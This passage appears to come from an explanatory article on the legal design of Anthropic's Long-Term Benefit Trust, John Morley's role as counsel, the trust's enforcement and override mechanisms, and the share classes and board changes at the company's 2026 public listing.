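States have continued to adopt the act despite the dispute. Sixteen had done so by 2023, according to a letter from James C. McKay Jr. (2023), who chaired the District of Columbia's uniform law commission. Vermont and Oklahoma adopted it in 2024. California's version took effect in January of that year and applies to decisions made since then, even in older trusts. The District of Columbia's version took effect in 2025. According to Morley's TalksOnLaw biography, 22 states have now adopted the act.

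The laws in those states differ. Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts* (2026) describes states altering the act to compete for trust business. Ruth's lawyer would still have to check the local version before telling Daniel what he could be sued for.

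## How did Anthropic come to credit Morley, and what did the design do?

In a note at the end of its 2023 announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic thanked Morley for "immeasurable assistance" in designing the Trust and "red teaming" it, which means looking for ways to break it. It also thanked David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, along with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. Anthropic did not say what each of them had contributed.

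The Trust replaced a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic had written into the documents for its first large investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to test and improve the legal structure and to think about who should serve. Anthropic's board spent a year looking for the first trustees.

Anthropic did not explain how it found Morley or when he joined the work, and there seems to be no public account of either. He may have helped with the 2021 committee or only with its replacement. Anthropic may have chosen him because he is one of the few scholars of corporate law who have also drafted a statute on trusts.

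### Whose lawyer was Morley?

Morley, Berger and Simmerman gave a slightly fuller account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in October 2023. They wrote that they had served as "outside counsel for Anthropic in designing and drafting this arrangement."

TalksOnLaw describes Morley as the primary drafter of the trust agreement and as the Trust's principal counsel since 2023. Both accounts can be true, because a lawyer might draft a trust for a company and then advise its trustees. But the two clients' interests could conflict. If the trustees asked for information that executives wanted to withhold, the Trust's lawyer and the company's lawyer would be on opposite sides.

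The evidence for Morley's company role is better than the evidence for the role TalksOnLaw describes. Two other lawyers who did the work signed the Harvard post with him, and the post is consistent with Anthropic's own credit to him. The three shared credit for the drafting without ranking themselves. Neither Anthropic nor the Trust appears to have publicly confirmed the second role. TalksOnLaw carries the podcast Morley co-hosts, so its staff are well placed to know, but it is hardly an independent source.

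The post is a poor guide to what Morley himself thinks about AI, because three lawyers wrote it together about a client's project. It attributes most of its claims about AI to Anthropic's founders, who believed that AI might soon become "immensely powerful," that laws and social norms did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that safety and commercial success went together. Speaking for themselves, the authors only called AI potentially one of the most transformative technologies of the time and the Trust an innovative response.

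### Creating a different kind of shareholder

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it had a trust. The directors of such a company must balance profit, the interests of those it affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic defines its public benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

That form allows directors to give up some profit for the public's sake, but it gives the public no way to make them do it. As Anthropic pointed out, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. People who live downwind of a factory usually can't bargain with the company as its customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to do far more harm to bystanders than pollution does, and also to bring them enormous benefits.

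The lawyers solved the problem by leaving these powers with shareholders and creating a shareholder with different motives. Anthropic issued the Trust a special Class T stock, which carried almost no financial claim on the company but allowed the trustees to elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's board had five seats at the time. The trustees would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would have a majority within four years in any event.

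Anthropic said it phased in the Trust's power slowly because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted a chance to fix mistakes before the Trust had full power. At the same time, it gave its newer investors their own board seat.

In the old business trusts Morley had studied, trustees held the whole business, but Anthropic's trustees hold only some of its stock. The corporation itself owns its computers, cash and AI models.

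Suppose Anthropic's executives want to transfer a very capable model to another company, and the trustees doubt that the buyer can protect it from theft. The Class T stock entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that these include transfers of sufficiently capable models. The trustees could ask for documents and raise objections with the board. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected. Once trustee-elected directors were a majority, those directors could stop the deal or dismiss the chief executive.

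This power is real but slow. The trustees have to act before the deal closes, and because directors are supposed to decide independently, they need to find directors who will share their judgment. In *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, the reporter Theo Francis described the Trust as able to block important decisions. The 2023 accounts mention only a right to notice, which suggests any blocking would have to come through the board.

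Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to get involved in ordinary business. For example, it wanted them to make sure that executives had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

### Who can hold the trustees to their job?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a stated purpose and not for particular beneficiaries. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, as grandchildren could if the trustee of their family trust misused its money. The trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

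A purpose trust therefore needs someone else who can go to court. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name that person, and Morley and colleagues wrote that this agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

These parties are an odd choice to protect humanity's interests. A large investor has an obvious reason to sue trustees who neglect profit, but much less reason to sue trustees who neglect safety. The company's directors might sue over safety because they have a duty to consider the mission, but they would be suing the people who can remove them. Still, somebody had to be able to stop a trustee who used the position for private gain, and letting anyone in the world sue would have led to too many lawsuits.

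Day to day, the trustees mostly hold one another accountable. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital chooses its own successors. Terms last only a year so that trustees regularly have to decide whether a colleague should stay. This makes it easier to replace a mediocre trustee than it would be in a family trust. But trustees will soon need the votes of the colleagues they are judging, which may make them lenient.

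A contract with Anthropic also allows the trustees to request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse if, for example, a request would expose customers' confidential information or require effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. Who decides what is "reasonable" could matter a great deal in a dispute, when the trustees would most need the information and the company might be reluctant to share it.

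Besides the five voting trustees, the Trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow powers. Its job is to make sure that Delaware courts and law govern the Trust. Powers are divided similarly in a directed trust, but Morley and his colleagues did not make this comparison, and the resemblance does not prove that his work on directed trusts influenced the design.

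### Could shareholders override the Trust?

The designers wanted a trust that investors could not easily undo, but they were also trying something new and expected to get parts of it wrong. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make important changes:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the directors.
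- A supermajority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense because the board's consent is a weak check on the trustees once they choose most of its members.

Morley and colleagues called the shareholder supermajority "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Investors would understandably want one, because five people with no money at stake choose their own successors and may come to control one of the world's most valuable companies. Without it, changing the arrangement would require the trustees' permission, even if they turned out to be foolish. The required supermajority was to grow as the company gained experience with the Trust and developed more powerful technology.

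But a trust that shareholders can abolish may not restrain them much. AI Lab Watch made this complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written while the trust agreement was still secret. Its author argued that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing the size of the supermajority, and that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might already hold much of the stock. These investors might never have to use their power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything investors disliked.

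The missing number mattered because "supermajority" could mean two-thirds or 90%. Suppose six investors held 70% of the votes and the founders held 15%. The six could abolish the Trust whenever they liked if the agreement required two-thirds, but the founders could stop them if it required 90%.

AI Lab Watch also listed the shareholders' right to enforce the Trust as a possible problem, but admitted not knowing what it meant. That worry seems misplaced, or at least much smaller than the worry that the Trust's terms could be rewritten to leave it powerless. Enforcement means asking a court to hold trustees to the existing terms.

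The author accepted that some other group might need power over the trustees, and objected mainly to the secrecy. The author could think of no good reason for it and suspected that the details would make Anthropic look bad. Morley and colleagues' case for the failsafe is a decent explanation of why an override should exist, but it does not explain why the public could not know how many votes the override required.

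The terms stayed secret for three years. In early October 2026, loops read Anthropic's latest charter and found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority. The writer concluded that any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. On October 22, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

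### What changed with the 2026 listing

Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the filing's 33 exhibits. Publishing the trust agreement met AI Lab Watch's main demand. The agreement includes the amendment process, so the supermajority thresholds should now be public too, unless Anthropic redacted them as it did large parts of its commercial contracts. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave the percentages in 2023.

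The listing also brought a new set of share classes, which Anthropic described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
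| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The board now has seven seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three, and one of the Trust's seats carries an extra approval requirement. The founders' single Class F share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so the founders can fill the other three seats and decide almost everything else that goes to a general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once the company has had fewer than three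 founders remaining for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

The Trust had the right to elect most of the directors, but in early October the trustees had filled only three of their four seats, according to loops, because one of their directors had resigned in May. Other shareholders had also chosen three directors, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust's directors did not have a majority during those months.

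Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. The employees would probably do so through their Class E stock. Rijo reported that they lose that stock if they go to work for a competitor.

If Mowshowitz is right, AI Lab Watch's fear about outside investors looks less pressing. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, by Zinner's account, but their Class N shares have no general vote. The people who run Anthropic and work there would hold the override instead. They may care more about its mission than an outside investor would. However, many of them also own stock, and the Trust was meant to give the board someone to answer to besides shareholders.

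Anthropic's executives also have a formal part in choosing trustees. The trustees must notify a board committee before they appoint anyone, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for this role, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board.

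The trustees are now the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

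Anthropic has also planned for losing the Trust. KSL reported that even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic would then be roughly where it started, with directors who must weigh the public interest and no shareholder whose job is to make them do it.

It is unclear whether Morley worked on any of the 2026 changes. The cover of the Anthropic filing lists lawyers from the company and from two law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields. Morley is not listed, but a lawyer who advised only the Trust would have no reason to be.
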